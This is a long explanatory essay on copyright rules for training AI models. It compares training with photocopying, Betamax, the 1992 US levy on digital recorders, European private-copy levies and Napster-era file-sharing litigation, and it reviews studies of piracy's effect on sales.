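# From file sharing to AI training: exceptions, licences and output rules for models trained on copyrighted works

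## Copies, exceptions and what a model copies

Copyright lets the creator of a book, song, photograph or film decide, for a limited time, who may copy it and on what terms. Developers of generative AI models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, copy millions of works to train them, often without asking, and the finished models sometimes output passages from those works. Copyright owners have sued. In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, written for an association of copyright owners, Kupferschmid (2026) counted more than 100 cases against AI companies, most of which depend on whether the law excuses the training.

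Legislators and judges have faced similar disputes over photocopiers, tape recorders, file sharing and scanned books. For AI training, they can allow the copying, require payment for it, or leave training alone and regulate what the models produce.

### The right to copy and its limits

Copyright law starts from the reproduction right, the owner's exclusive right to make copies of a work. *Article 9* of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, says that only authors may authorise reproduction "in any manner or form". The members of WIPO (1996), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, agreed in a treaty that storing a work as a computer file counts as reproduction. The same treaty protects expression but not ideas, so a writer can own a particular story about a detective who turns out to be the murderer, but not the idea for it.

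This right was fairly easy to enforce while copying took a printing press, because a pirate printer had premises and stock to lose. Photocopiers and tape recorders moved copying into libraries and living rooms, where a lawsuit would cost many times what any one copy was worth. Digital files can be copied thousands of times without losing quality, and each copy costs almost nothing. In 1982 David Ladd, then head of the US Copyright Office, warned of "floodtides" of pirated films and records. The Berkeley law professor Samuelson (2025), in *Generative AI*, sees a similar alarm in the AI cases, but concludes from the older cases that a large number of copies does not by itself prove harm to a market.

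File sharing involved millions of people who each copied a few works, while AI training involves a few companies that each copy millions. This makes the copiers easier to find, but it is very hard to find everyone whose work they copied.

The right has also long had exceptions, which are rules that permit a use without the owner's consent, with or without payment. Critics need to be able to quote a book even if its author objects, and teachers can't realistically negotiate permission for every handout. KEI's *The Berne Convention revisions for limitations and exceptions to copyright* lists quotation, teaching and compulsory licences for music among the exceptions in the treaty. American courts developed the fair use exception in the mid-nineteenth century, according to Wiki Law School's *Copyright Law/Fair Use and Other Exemptions from the Exclusive Rights*.

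Fair use is open-ended. The statute, *17 U.S.C. §107. Limitations on exclusive rights*, names examples such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and then gives judges four factors to weigh:

1. The purpose and character of the use. A transformative use, one with a new purpose or character, leans towards fairness. Commercial use leans against it.
2. The nature of the work. A novel gets stronger protection than a factual report.
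3. The amount taken, and whether the purpose called for that much.
4. The effect on the market. Does the copying cost the owner sales or licence fees? On a newer theory, market dilution, a model also harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even when none of them copies anything.

Treating unpaid licence fees as a loss raises what Samuelson calls the circularity problem. If an owner's willingness to sell a licence were enough to prove a loss, any owner could rule out fair use of a work by offering to license it.

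Judges weigh the fair use factors together rather than tallying them, and the copier must prove that the use is fair. The U.S. Copyright Office stresses in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. A ruling on one stage of a model's development or use therefore does not necessarily settle the next.

The international three-step test, also in Article 9 of the Berne Convention, binds the legislatures that write exceptions. An exception may cover only "certain special cases". It may not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, which roughly means the ordinary ways owners earn money from it. It also may not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests, so it may cause some harm, but not disproportionate harm. Berne applied these conditions to copying. According to a WIPO committee paper,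 later treaties, including the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, extended them to exceptions in general.

### One novel inside a model

Suppose a novelist still holds the rights to a book she published in 2019, and a company is building a language model, a program that writes by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Verfassungsblog (2025) divides the legal problem into the training, the model itself and the output. Training alone involves several kinds of copy, which different people may make.

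Before a model can be trained on a book, someone has to download a copy. The file may come from a publisher under contract, from a crawl of the public web, or from a shadow library, an online collection of books or papers copied without permission. The company that trains the model may not be the one that downloaded the file. For example, Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source, became part of a public dataset called the Pile, which other people then used to train models.

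Downloading a novel makes a copy, so the reproduction right applies. An American developer will plead fair use, while a European one will rely on the exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large bodies of text or data. Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, describe the two main rules, both from a 2019 EU directive. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and copyright owners cannot exclude their works from it. Article 4 also covers commercial mining, but owners can opt out by declaring their works excluded. Both articles require lawful access to the work.

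Next the novel goes into a dataset. The developer, or a firm that compiles data for others, converts the file, strips out clutter and sometimes deletes the author's name and the copyright notice. Compilers may also include favoured material several times, which makes a model more likely to store it. Each saved version is another copy under the same laws. In American law, deleting the dataset afterwards does not undo the copying. In Europe, Article 4 allows commercial miners to keep copies only as long as the mining requires, whereas research organisations may keep theirs.

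During training, the company moves the dataset to fast storage and feeds it through the model in batches. The software compares the model's prediction with the novel's actual next word, adjusts the weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) to improve the prediction, and repeats this across the whole dataset. The batches are also copied briefly into computer memory. American law counts a copy only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". One appeals court held that a program loaded into memory for a technician's use met that standard, while another held that a television stream passing through a buffer for 1.2 seconds did not. The question may hardly matter for the novel, because the company has already made longer-lasting copies of it.

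The European argument is instead about whether the TDM exceptions cover training. Stober and Dornis acknowledge that the prevailing view is that they do, but reject it. They argue that mining extracts knowledge from texts, while generative training aims to produce more things that look like them. The EU Court of Justice is considering this question in a case against Google. The referring court also asked whether training is reproduction at all, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to Rule on AI Chatbots and Copyright in Landmark Case*.

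A model's weights mostly hold general patterns, but sometimes they hold the text itself. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) says that a model has memorised a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. For example, researchers cited by the Copyright Office gave Meta's Llama 3 model the first word of Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The model assigned a probability of 20 per cent to "green" and more than 90 per cent to each later word. Together, these probabilities give the model a more than one in seven chance of producing the whole sentence from its first word.

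Models vary in how much of a novel they hold in this way, and courts have disagreed on whether such weights are legally a copy. The Copyright Office thinks there is a strong argument that they are when the model has memorised the work, since a digital photograph is also stored as numbers that people can't read as an image. If that is right, anyone who downloads the weights also copies whatever part of the novel they contain. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to take, and the Office noted in 2025 that people had downloaded one version of Llama 3 more than six million times in a month.

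Finally, the model may output a passage it has memorised. Cooper and Grimmelmann call this extraction when the user sets out to get the memorised text, and regurgitation when the model produces it whatever the user intended. A long verbatim passage probably infringes the reproduction right itself, and an exception for training does not automatically cover it. That leaves the question of who made the copy, the user who typed the prompt or the company that runs the model. When the *New York Times* showed ChatGPT reproducing its articles, OpenAI blamed manipulative prompting. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could also find the newspaper's lead story in a toothpick, given the right way of measuring and translating it. I find Cooper and Grimmelmann's description better. Put plainly, they reply that a toothpick has no special connection to any article, while a model that has memorised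 an article will produce it far more readily than text it was not trained on.

Many chatbots search the web or a stored database when a user asks a question and add what they find to the prompt. A chatbot can therefore copy a passage of a novel from the prompt rather than reproduce it from the model's weights, even if the novel was never in the training data.

### The grey zone

The law neither clearly permits nor effectively stops much of this copying. Home taping was once in the same position. Samuelson cites a study in which four in ten Americans had taped music at home. The record industry wanted to ban all private copies, but a ban on that many people was never plausible.

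Training on the novel in the United States is in a similar position today. In 2025, two trial judges accepted fair use for training language models, according to Ohio State University Libraries. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the first appeals court to rule on AI training rejected fair use in September 2026, in a case about a legal search tool. So the company cannot be sure that its copying is lawful. The novelist can sue, but the model will be finished long before a judgment, and the Authors Guild told the Copyright Office that no technology could yet effectively remove entire works from a trained model at scale.

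### Permit, price or police

Three kinds of rule could settle the matter, but none is best for both developers and owners. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded policy brief, is right at least that easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for owners.

If a copyright exception covers training, an AI company can copy a novel without paying the novelist for that use. If the company bought a copy, she receives her share of that one sale. Under a clear statutory exception, nobody has to do anything before the copying begins, and the novelist bears the loss if the legislature underestimated the harm. Fair use leaves more of the risk with the company, because a court may rule years later that the copying was unlawful.

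Under an opt-out, the novelist has to reserve her rights in a form that machines can read, and the company has to find the reservation and obey it. If either fails to do so, her book goes into the training data. A common way to signal an opt-out is robots.txt, a file with instructions for the programs that crawl websites. Only the person who controls a website can set it, so it doesn't help her with a copy on a pirate site.

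A licence requires an AI company to pay for the works it copies. Under a voluntary licence, the company must find the owner and agree a price before copying, and do without the book if the owner refuses. It also risks paying the wrong person. Samuelson asks whether the training rights belong to publishers or to authors who signed their contracts before anyone had considered this use.

A collective licence reduces the need to search for individual owners, because one body sells permission for many owners' works and distributes the money. A novelist has to join, and her share then depends on how that body divides the money. For uses other than AI training, some European countries have extended collective licences, which cover every work in a class unless the owner withdraws, even if she has never heard of the scheme. Under a statutory licence, the law grants permission to everyone who pays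 a set rate, and the novelist cannot refuse. The rate may be too low for her or too high for the company, and the Copyright Office warns that such licences are difficult to undo once an industry has grown used to them.

Technology companies object that the payments would be trivial. If a $100 million fund were split equally among ten million books, each would earn $10, before the cost of tracing owners. Samuelson expects transaction costs to exceed the payouts. Authors and publishers answer that companies are already signing voluntary deals, so there is no market failure for a statute to fix. The Copyright Office largely agreed with them. It advised letting the market develop and trying extended collective licences where gaps remain.

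An output rule attaches duties or liability to what the model produces. The company doesn't pay for copying a novel to train the model, but it must keep passages from appearing in the output by refusing certain prompts, checking answers against a database of protected works, or retraining the model so that it stores less. The company is liable if a passage gets through, but a filter that is too strict will also block lawful quotations, such as one a student requests. The novelist must still find out what a chatbot has produced in other people's private conversations.

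Biga argues that the input stage, where works are copied for training, is not necessarily the most effective place to protect copyright owners. That is plausible for verbatim copying, which a filter on the model's output could block. But a filter would not prevent market dilution, where generated books compete with an author's work without containing any of her sentences. It also offers weak protection once the model's weights are public, since anyone can run the model without the filter.

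Lawmakers can combine exceptions, licences and output rules. Europe's opt-out already combines the first two, since the exception applies until an owner reserves the rights, and some owners then sell mining licences. In the United States, an output rule can be part of an exception, because the Copyright Office counts controls on outputs as one factor in whether training is fair use.

Photocopying was also governed by a mixture of court rulings, a statutory exemption and licensing. An American court held that librarians at the National Institutes of Health could copy journal articles for researchers, and Congress then wrote an exemption for library research. Publishers meanwhile gained a licensing agent, the Copyright Clearance Center. When scientists at the oil company Texaco copied articles for their own research, a court held that this was not fair use. Samuelson attributes that ruling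 to the fact that a licence was by then on sale.

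## Home recording: the Betamax ruling and the levy on blank media

The film studios Universal and Disney could not practically sue the millions of people who taped television programmes at home, so in 1976 they sued Sony, which made the Betamax video recorder. The Betamax had its own tuner and a timer, so it could record one channel while its owner watched another or was out. The studios sought nothing from viewers, but they wanted damages from Sony and an order that would either stop sales or force Sony to make the machines incapable of recording copyrighted broadcasts.

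The claim against Sony was one of secondary liability, or responsibility for infringement by someone else. The trial judge rejected it, and an appeals court accepted it. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

### The Betamax ruling

The majority first had to decide when the seller of a copying machine is liable for buyers' infringement. The copyright statute had no rule on this, so Justice John Paul Stevens borrowed one from patent law, under which the seller of an ordinary article of commerce is not liable merely because some buyers use it to infringe. The seller of a copying machine is therefore not liable for buyers' infringement if the machine is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

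The Betamax passed this test partly because many copyright owners did not object to home recording. Officials from the baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they didn't mind it, as did Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day. One educational station in Los Angeles published a guide that allowed at least some home taping of 62 of its 107 programmes. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10 per cent of television programming, and the Court's majority would not let them decide for the other copyright owners.

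The majority also held that taping without permission was fair use if viewers did it to watch the programme later, a practice called time-shifting. The use was private and non-commercial. Viewers had copied whole programmes, which normally counts against fair use, but broadcasters had already invited them to watch those programmes for free.

The remaining question was the effect on the market. For a non-commercial use, the majority required the copyright owner to show "some meaningful likelihood" of future harm. The studios did not have to prove that they had already lost money or certainly would. The majority was willing to presume harm from commercial uses, but the Court cut back that presumption in a 1994 case about a rap parody.

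The studios admitted that the Betamax had not harmed them so far, and the trial judge had found little behind their predictions:

- They feared that ratings would miss people who taped a programme, but the ratings company Nielsen could already detect when a Betamax was recording.
- They expected owners to watch less live television and go to the cinema less. In Sony's survey, 81.9 per cent watched at least as much regular television as before, and 83.2 per cent said their cinema-going had not changed.
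- They expected viewers to skip the advertisements, but only a quarter of owners fast-forwarded through them.
- They thought reruns would lose their audience. The judge pointed out that a bigger first audience raised the price of a rerun.

The studios' experts conceded that watching a tape once and erasing it would not do much harm. The studios' greatest concern was the owner's loss of control over the programme, which they called "a point of important philosophy".

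This evidence was enough to decide the case, but it was narrow. The surveys covered several hundred owners in 1978, when the machines were new. The fair use ruling was also limited to time-shifting. Many owners were building collections of tapes as well, and the Court's majority never decided whether that was lawful. Justice Harry Blackmun noted in dissent that some of Sony's advertisements encouraged buyers to "build a library". The case also did not cover cable television, pay television or people who swapped tapes.

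The ruling helps AI developers less than it helped Sony. Sony copied no programmes itself, but a company that downloads a novel for training makes the copy, so the ruling's test for copying machines does not excuse it. The ruling bears more directly on outputs that users request. Samuelson points out that many of the AI lawsuits include secondary liability claims, and that these may fail, as the claim against Sony did, if the users' requests are fair use.

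The studios had also proposed a compromise in which Sony would keep selling recorders and pay them a continuing royalty. The majority dismissed this as an attempt to license a monopoly over video recorders that the studios did not have. Any charge for home recording would have to come from Congress. While the case was pending, Congress had bills before it to exempt home taping or create a compulsory licence, but it had chosen to wait.

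### The bargain of 1992

Ordinary cassettes picked up more hiss with each round of copying, but digital audio tape lost almost no quality. In 1990 music copyright owners sued Sony, in *Cahn v. Sony*, to keep digital tape recorders off the American market. They had a stronger argument than the film studios had in the Betamax case, because people would mostly use these machines to make permanent copies of music.

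Under the settlement, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, copyright owners could no longer sue consumers for non-commercial copying of music, whether digital or analogue. In return, Congress imposed two duties on the manufacturers and importers of digital recorders.

Each digital audio recorder had to contain the Serial Copy Management System, which limited serial copying, meaning the making of copies from copies. The system read a code showing whether a recording was an original. The owner of a disc could copy it to tape as often as she liked, but the system would stop a friend from making digital copies of her tape.

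The other duty was to pay a levy, which the text of the Act published by WIPO sets at 2 per cent of the manufacturer's or importer's price for a recorder and 3 per cent for blank media. The levy on a single recorder was at least $1 and at most $8. The first company to make or import the product and distribute it paid the levy, and the charge was not shown to buyers.

Congress also specified in the statute how the money would be divided. Out of every $100, before administrative costs, the owners of the sound recordings (usually record companies) received $38.40 and featured artists $25.60. Songwriters and music publishers received $16.67 each. Backing musicians and singers received the remaining $2.67 or so.

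Nobody knew which songs people were taping, so if the members of a group couldn't agree on how to divide their share, a tribunal divided it according to how widely each recording had been distributed. For songs, it could also count broadcasts. This was workable, but it paid for popularity rather than copying, so a band whose fans bought one album and taped it for all their friends would have received little.

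### How computers got around the levy

The Act covered only machines whose recording function had the "primary purpose" of copying digital music. Computers could copy music, but the Act didn't cover them because people also used them for spreadsheets and letters. The computer industry had lobbied for this exclusion, which probably looked harmless in 1992 because a single CD would have filled hundreds of floppy disks.

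MP3 compression, which shrinks music files to about a twelfth of their size, made it practical to store music on computers. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a portable player the size of an audio cassette that held about an hour of music copied from a computer. The record industry's association sued because Diamond had neither paid the levy nor installed the copy control.

In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, Judge O'Scannlain (1999) concluded that Diamond owed no levy on the Rio. The levy applied only to devices that copied from a "digital musical recording" or from a transmission such as a radio broadcast. A digital musical recording was an object containing only sounds and material incidental to them, such as a CD. The Rio copied from a hard drive, which did not qualify because it also contained programs. The appeals court held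 that this was not copying from a transmission either.

The trial judge had warned that this reading would defeat the Act, since anyone could avoid the levy by passing music through a computer first. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true, but thought Congress seemed to have created the loophole deliberately. The Act's copy control didn't work for MP3 files either, because they generally carried no code about their origin. A recorder with the system installed would have treated each one as an original and allowed further copies. The Rio couldn't pass its files on to another device by itself, so it permitted less copying than the official system did.

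The levy never raised much money, and eventually it raised almost none. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Financial Statement for Compulsory Licenses*, companies paid $3.7 million for 2001. Songwriters as a group had a one-sixth share, about $617,000 before costs. The Library of Congress recorded $4,000 in receipts in fiscal 2022. Its *Statutory Licensing Fiduciary Assets* (2025) shows no receipts in fiscal 2023 or 2024, and $155,000 left in the fund.

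People kept copying music, but on machines that Congress had left out of the levy. A later proposal would have used a levy to make non-commercial file sharing legal, and Samuelson counts it among the collective schemes that failed.

### Fair compensation in Europe

European countries have had levies for much longer. Germany introduced one on recording equipment in 1965, and the European Union's 2001 copyright directive gave such schemes a common legal basis. The directive lets member states allow individuals to copy works for private, non-commercial use if copyright owners receive "fair compensation". A state can avoid a levy by not allowing private copying, and it may not have to require any payment where the harm is minimal.

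In France, a commission of copyright owners, manufacturers and consumers sets the levy rates, while in Germany collecting societies negotiate them with manufacturers' associations and take disputes to arbitration or court. Negotiators usually start with surveys of how much music and film people copy onto a phone or memory card. They then put a value on those copies and convert it into a fixed charge per device, which often rises with storage capacity. These charges raise hundreds of millions of euros a year across the EU, compared with at most a few thousand dollars in recent American accounts.

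The difference comes mainly from what the levy covers. In *Copydan Båndkopi* (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that a state could charge a levy on memory cards in mobile phones even if copying was only a secondary function. An American importer of the same card would owe nothing unless it was mainly marketed for recording music or consumers mostly used it for that. The European levy is much harder to avoid by inventing a new device, but people who never copy a song also pay it.

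In *Padawan* (2010), a Spanish case about blank discs and music players, the EU Court of Justice accepted that states could charge sellers a levy, which they would pass on to customers, because finding each private copier was impractical. But it ruled out applying the levy indiscriminately to equipment that companies bought for purposes clearly unrelated to private copying. Spain then tried paying copyright owners out of the state budget. The court rejected this in 2016 because nothing ensured that private copiers, rather than taxpayers in general, bore the cost.

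The harm that a levy should compensate is just as contentious. *Padawan* tied compensation to the harm that private copying causes copyright owners. In *ACI Adam* (2014) the court added that a levy must not compensate for copies from unlawful sources, so buyers of blank discs could not be made to pay for piracy. That is fair to honest customers, but it leaves copyright owners without payment for the copying that probably worries them most. With streaming, a tariff based on storage capacity can rise even as the harm falls, because subscribers may copy less music while their phones hold more data.

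Copying has also moved from devices to online storage. In 2022, in a case brought by the Austrian collecting society Austro-Mechana, the court held that the private copying exception could cover copies on a cloud server, so European law did not need a new definition of a recorder to include them. Copyright owners must be compensated for those copies, but a state need not charge the cloud company if levies on phones and computers already raise enough money.

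### A levy on generative AI

The best-developed proposal for an AI levy comes from Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam. In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, he argues for charging providers of generative AI systems for what their systems produce, rather than for the works used in training. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a provider would pay a lump sum when its system's output could substitute for works by human authors. The money would go into social and cultural funds that improve authors' living and working conditions.

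Senftleben would charge every provider that offers its product in the EU, mainly because if Europe charged for training instead, companies could train elsewhere and European developers would be at a disadvantage. The charge would apply wherever the company had trained its model. This avoids one version of the Rio problem, because a company could not escape payment by moving or changing an earlier technical step.

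It does not settle which products to charge for. A chatbot is an easy case, but companies also build text generation into search engines, word processors and phones. If legislators charged only for products whose primary purpose was generating text or images, they would repeat the mistake of 1992. They would do better to follow the European rule on memory cards and include products that generate text or images as a secondary function, perhaps at a reduced rate. Models with published weights are harder, because the company that published them may have no revenue to charge, and no shop sells the copies that people run at home.

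The funds would avoid the hopeless task of working out which novel contributed to which answer. Europe has a precedent in Austria, which has put half of its private copying levy into social and cultural institutions. The Court of Justice accepted in 2013 that this could be lawful if the institutions really benefited those entitled to compensation. But a novelist whose books were all used to train a model might receive nothing because she didn't qualify for a grant, while a writer with no work in the training data could benefit.

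That result makes sense if the levy is meant to compensate for lost work rather than for copying. Senftleben expects machines to replace some human authors in fields from journalism to music, which is close to the harm known as market dilution. That harm would be difficult to measure. The Betamax studios couldn't show a loss from copies of their own films, and here an official would have to estimate how much all human authors had lost to output that may copy none of them. A legislature would probably settle on a politically acceptable rate.

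In Germany, the legal scholar Josef Drexl has proposed that AI companies pay a levy to the press and creative workers. According to heise online's *Legal scholars*, Drexl also suggests a separate citizen levy for journalism, similar to the German broadcasting contribution. Voters would decide each year which press publishers received the money, and publishers might have to meet quality standards and devote a minimum share of their spending to journalists' pay. New devices could not erode a charge on citizens, but the public would be paying for damage that AI companies had helped to cause, and a publisher's share would depend on its popularity with voters rather than on how much of its work a model had used.

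Desai and Riedl (2024), in *Between Copyright and Computer Science*, borrow directly from the 1992 Act. Their more ambitious idea is a secure repository where researchers could pay to train models on books without receiving the files, and authors would get a share of the payments. Since that might need an act of Congress to set rates, they also suggest an added fee on book sales that would go to authors, which they consider simpler. They would accept the fee only if the law also permitted training on large book collections, including those from shadow libraries.

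This is the weakest of the proposals as a way of making AI companies pay. The fee would be charged on book sales, so a company that took its books from a shadow library would pay nothing, while ordinary readers might pay more for a paperback. The revenue would not grow as companies trained more models, and if AI-generated books displaced human ones, it would shrink when authors most needed it.

Desai and Riedl's condition also risks leaving authors with a fee that raises very little while the permission to train remains permanent. Under the 1992 Act, consumers kept their exemption even after the levy's revenue had dwindled. Congress could reduce that risk by charging the companies that rely on the permission and by making the permission expire unless legislators renewed it together with the rate.

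## Napster and its successors: lawsuits, measured harm and the turn to licensed services

The American levy on digital recorders did not apply to computers, and in 1999 a free program called Napster let people copy music from one another's hard drives. Record companies had mostly stopped selling singles, so anyone who wanted one song usually had to buy a whole CD, while on Napster the song was free. *Could AI music be the industry's next Napster moment?* (Vázquez, 2025) reports that the service reached 80 million users before it closed in 2001.

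### The central index

A user installed the Napster program and put her MP3 files in a shared folder. When she logged on, the program sent the names of those files to Napster's servers, which added them to a directory of the files available from users then online. The music stayed on her computer. When another user searched for a song or an artist, the server returned a list of matching file names. Once he picked a file, the server gave his computer the internet address of hers, and his computer copied the file directly from hers.

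Napster itself copied no music, so the record companies had to sue it over its users' infringement. In July 2000 a trial judge ordered it to stop helping people copy the companies' songs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld most of that order in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001).

The judges first had to decide whether Napster's users were infringing copyright. Napster argued that some were sampling music before buying it and others were downloading songs they already owned on CD, which made them much like Betamax owners. The judges answered that Betamax owners watched their tapes at home, whereas a song listed on Napster was available to millions of other people. Napster users also kept the whole song permanently, while the record companies' own free samples ran for 30 to 60 seconds or stopped working after a while.

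The record companies also had better evidence of harm than the film studios had brought against Sony. One of their experts surveyed college students about why they used Napster and how it affected their purchases, and another found that file sharing had reduced album sales near colleges. Napster's expert thought that sharing sold more CDs than it displaced, but the trial judge declined to rely on him because he had barely supervised his survey. The companies were also preparing to sell downloads, and would struggle to do so while the same songs were available for free.

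The remaining question was whether Napster itself was liable. American courts recognised two kinds of secondary liability. Contributory infringement, at the time, meant knowingly helping someone to infringe. Vicarious infringement meant profiting from infringement that the company had the right and ability to stop.

Under the Betamax ruling, the judges would not hold Napster liable merely for building a system that could also carry lawful files. But the record industry's association had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files, and the songs were still available. Napster could have found them with its own search function and blocked the users who offered them. The company was liable because its index, which made the service easy to use, also gave it knowledge of the infringement and control over it.

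Napster asked to pay a royalty instead of facing an injunction, but the judges refused to give it that "easy out". They narrowed the order, so that contributory liability would cover only specific files that Napster knew about and failed to block. Napster began to filter songs by file name, but users misspelled the names to get round the filter. The service went offline in July 2001.

### Networks without an index

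Two other companies, Grokster and StreamCast, were already giving away programs that searched users' computers without a central server to index the files. Grokster's software turned some users' machines into "supernodes", which kept temporary lists of the files on the computers connected to them and passed searches on to one another. Some versions of StreamCast's program, Morpheus, had no supernodes, and each computer forwarded searches to the computers connected to it. Neither company could see which files users were copying.

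Two lower courts accepted this as a defence. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the programs, and a statistician hired by the copyright owners calculated that nearly 90 per cent of the files on Grokster's network were copyrighted. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower courts in *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005). It held that anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement. The company must have shown that purpose by what it said or did, and knowing that customers infringe is not enough.

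There was plenty of evidence that the companies meant to promote infringement. One of StreamCast's draft advertisements asked where users had gone "when the lights went off at Napster", and its chief technology officer wrote that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued". Both companies courted Napster's former users, and neither tried to filter out copyrighted songs. They made their money from advertising, so their income rose with use that was mostly unlawful, though the Court noted that this income alone would not have proved intent.

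This rule, known as inducement, works well against companies whose emails reveal an intent to promote infringement. A company that gave away the same software without leaving such evidence might have escaped liability, because the justices declined to decide how much lawful use a product needs to qualify for protection under the Betamax ruling.

Careful companies have been even safer since March 2026, when the Supreme Court threw out a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that had kept serving subscribers after repeated warnings that they were sharing music. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), contributory infringement now requires a company to have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright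 Law* (2026), the law professor Tyler Ochoa says the majority seems to have rejected the older test of knowledge plus material contribution, which the Ninth Circuit had used against Napster. A new Napster might therefore defeat a contributory claim, but it would still be exposed to a vicarious one, because it could police its index and would gain from not doing so.

### Twenty-four songs

From 2003 the record companies also sued thousands of people who shared files. The best-known defendant was Jammie Thomas-Rasset of Minnesota. In 2005 investigators working for the companies found a user called "tereastarr" on the file-sharing network Kazaa, with more than 1,700 music files in her shared folder. They traced her internet address to a provider, which identified her in response to a subpoena. When she refused to settle, the companies sued her over 24 of the songs.

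American law lets a copyright owner claim damages without proving any loss. The range is $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Three juries and a judge then came to very different figures, which the Eighth Circuit's *Capitol Records, Inc. v. Jammie Thomas-Rasset* (2012) records:

| Decision | Per song | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First jury, 2007 | $9,250 | $222,000 |
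| Second jury, 2009 | $80,000 | $1,920,000 |
| Judge's reduction | $2,250 | $54,000 |
| Third jury, 2010 | $62,500 | $1,500,000 |
| Judge's second reduction | $2,250 | $54,000 |
| Appeals court, 2012 | $9,250 | $222,000 |

The appeals court held that the Constitution forbids only awards "wholly disproportioned to the offense", and that Congress has wide latitude in setting them. EFF, a digital rights group that supported her, pointed out that the songs sold for perhaps $2 or less, so the award for each song was more than 4,000 times its price. That comparison is a little unfair because she had also offered the songs to everyone else on the network, though the investigators had no direct evidence that any other user had downloaded one from her. Even the statutory minimum would have been $18,000.

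An award like this could frighten people, but few defendants could pay $222,000, so it could not fund musicians.

### Counting lost sales

Music sales fell after Napster appeared, but that alone doesn't show how much of the fall file sharing caused. Comparing the purchases of people who share files with those of people who don't can mislead too. As *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2014) explains, keen music fans tend to share more and buy more, and nobody knows how much they would have bought without piracy. A Dutch survey of 1,500 people relied on such a comparison. It found that people who downloaded illegally bought as many CDs as those who didn't, and took this as a sign that downloading need not threaten sales. When the economist Alejandro Zentner allowed for people's taste for music in a survey of 15,000 Europeans, he found that file sharing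 reduced the probability of buying music by 30 per cent.

In the most famous study, Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf found no statistically significant effect of file sharing on American album sales. They compared sales with downloads from two file-sharing servers in late 2002. They needed something that made piracy easier without otherwise affecting sales, and chose German school holidays. German users supplied about one in six of the files that Americans downloaded, and pupils on holiday had more time to share. If piracy hurt sales, American sales should have dipped when German schools closed.

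Stan Liebowitz, the study's most persistent critic, doubted that German school holidays were a reliable way to measure file sharing's effect on American record sales. The holidays overlap with Christmas, when Americans buy more records anyway. The study's estimates also implied that an extra 3.6 million German pupils on holiday would raise American file sharing by half. Liebowitz argued that, by the same arithmetic, American file sharing should have dropped to zero in the seven weeks out of 17 when no German schools were closed, which is absurd. The objection seems strong enough that the study can't support the claim that piracy was harmless, though it doesn't show how much harm piracy did.

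For *Piracy on the High C's* (2006), Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel surveyed American college students and used their access to broadband to isolate the effect of downloading. They estimated that every five albums downloaded displaced about one purchase, and possibly more. Among students at the University of Pennsylvania, downloading cut average spending on recent hit albums from $126 to $100 but left students an average of $70 better off, because they also obtained music they would never have paid for. Students are not typical of music buyers, and the survey relied on their memory of what they had bought.

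Other estimates are hard to compare because they measure different things. Seung-Hyun Hong attributed about a fifth of the fall in American music sales during the Napster period to file sharing, mostly in households with children. In *Piracy Landscape Study*, written for the US patent office, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2020) found that 29 of 33 peer-reviewed papers, covering films, books and television as well as music, reported significant harm to legal sales. That count does not measure the size of the harm, but it is hard to reconcile with an effect of zero.

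Lost sales matter to the public mainly if they lead to less new music. Waldfogel tested for this effect in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (2012). He built one index of quality from critics' retrospective lists of the best albums and two more from sales and airplay, on the reasoning that good music keeps selling and getting played as it ages. None showed a decline in the quality of music released after Napster. Revenue had fallen, but so had the cost of recording an album and getting it to listeners. The result suggests that an industry can lose a large part of its income without the supply of new work collapsing, though there might have been even more good music without piracy.

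### What brought buyers back

Laws against file sharers could raise sales, at least for a while. In April 2009 Sweden made it easier for copyright owners to identify the person behind an internet address. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland in *Piracy and Music Sales* (2014). They found that internet traffic fell by 16 per cent and music sales rose by 36 per cent during the first six months. After that the effect almost disappeared, probably because few people were caught.

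France set up an agency, HADOPI, that could warn people who shared files and eventually ask a judge to cut off their internet access. Danaher and colleagues compared sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with those in other European countries. French song sales rose by 22.5 per cent and album sales by 25 per cent relative to the others, with larger gains in heavily pirated genres such as rap. Sales began to rise while politicians were still debating the law, well before the agency sent its first warning, so publicity seems to have caused much of the increase.

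Closing a piracy site had a weaker effect. In *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure* (2015), Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert tracked individual users' clicks before and after the shutdown of a popular film site. Piracy fell briefly, then users moved to other piracy sites, and few turned to licensed services. The piracy market also became more fragmented, which would have made the next shutdown harder.

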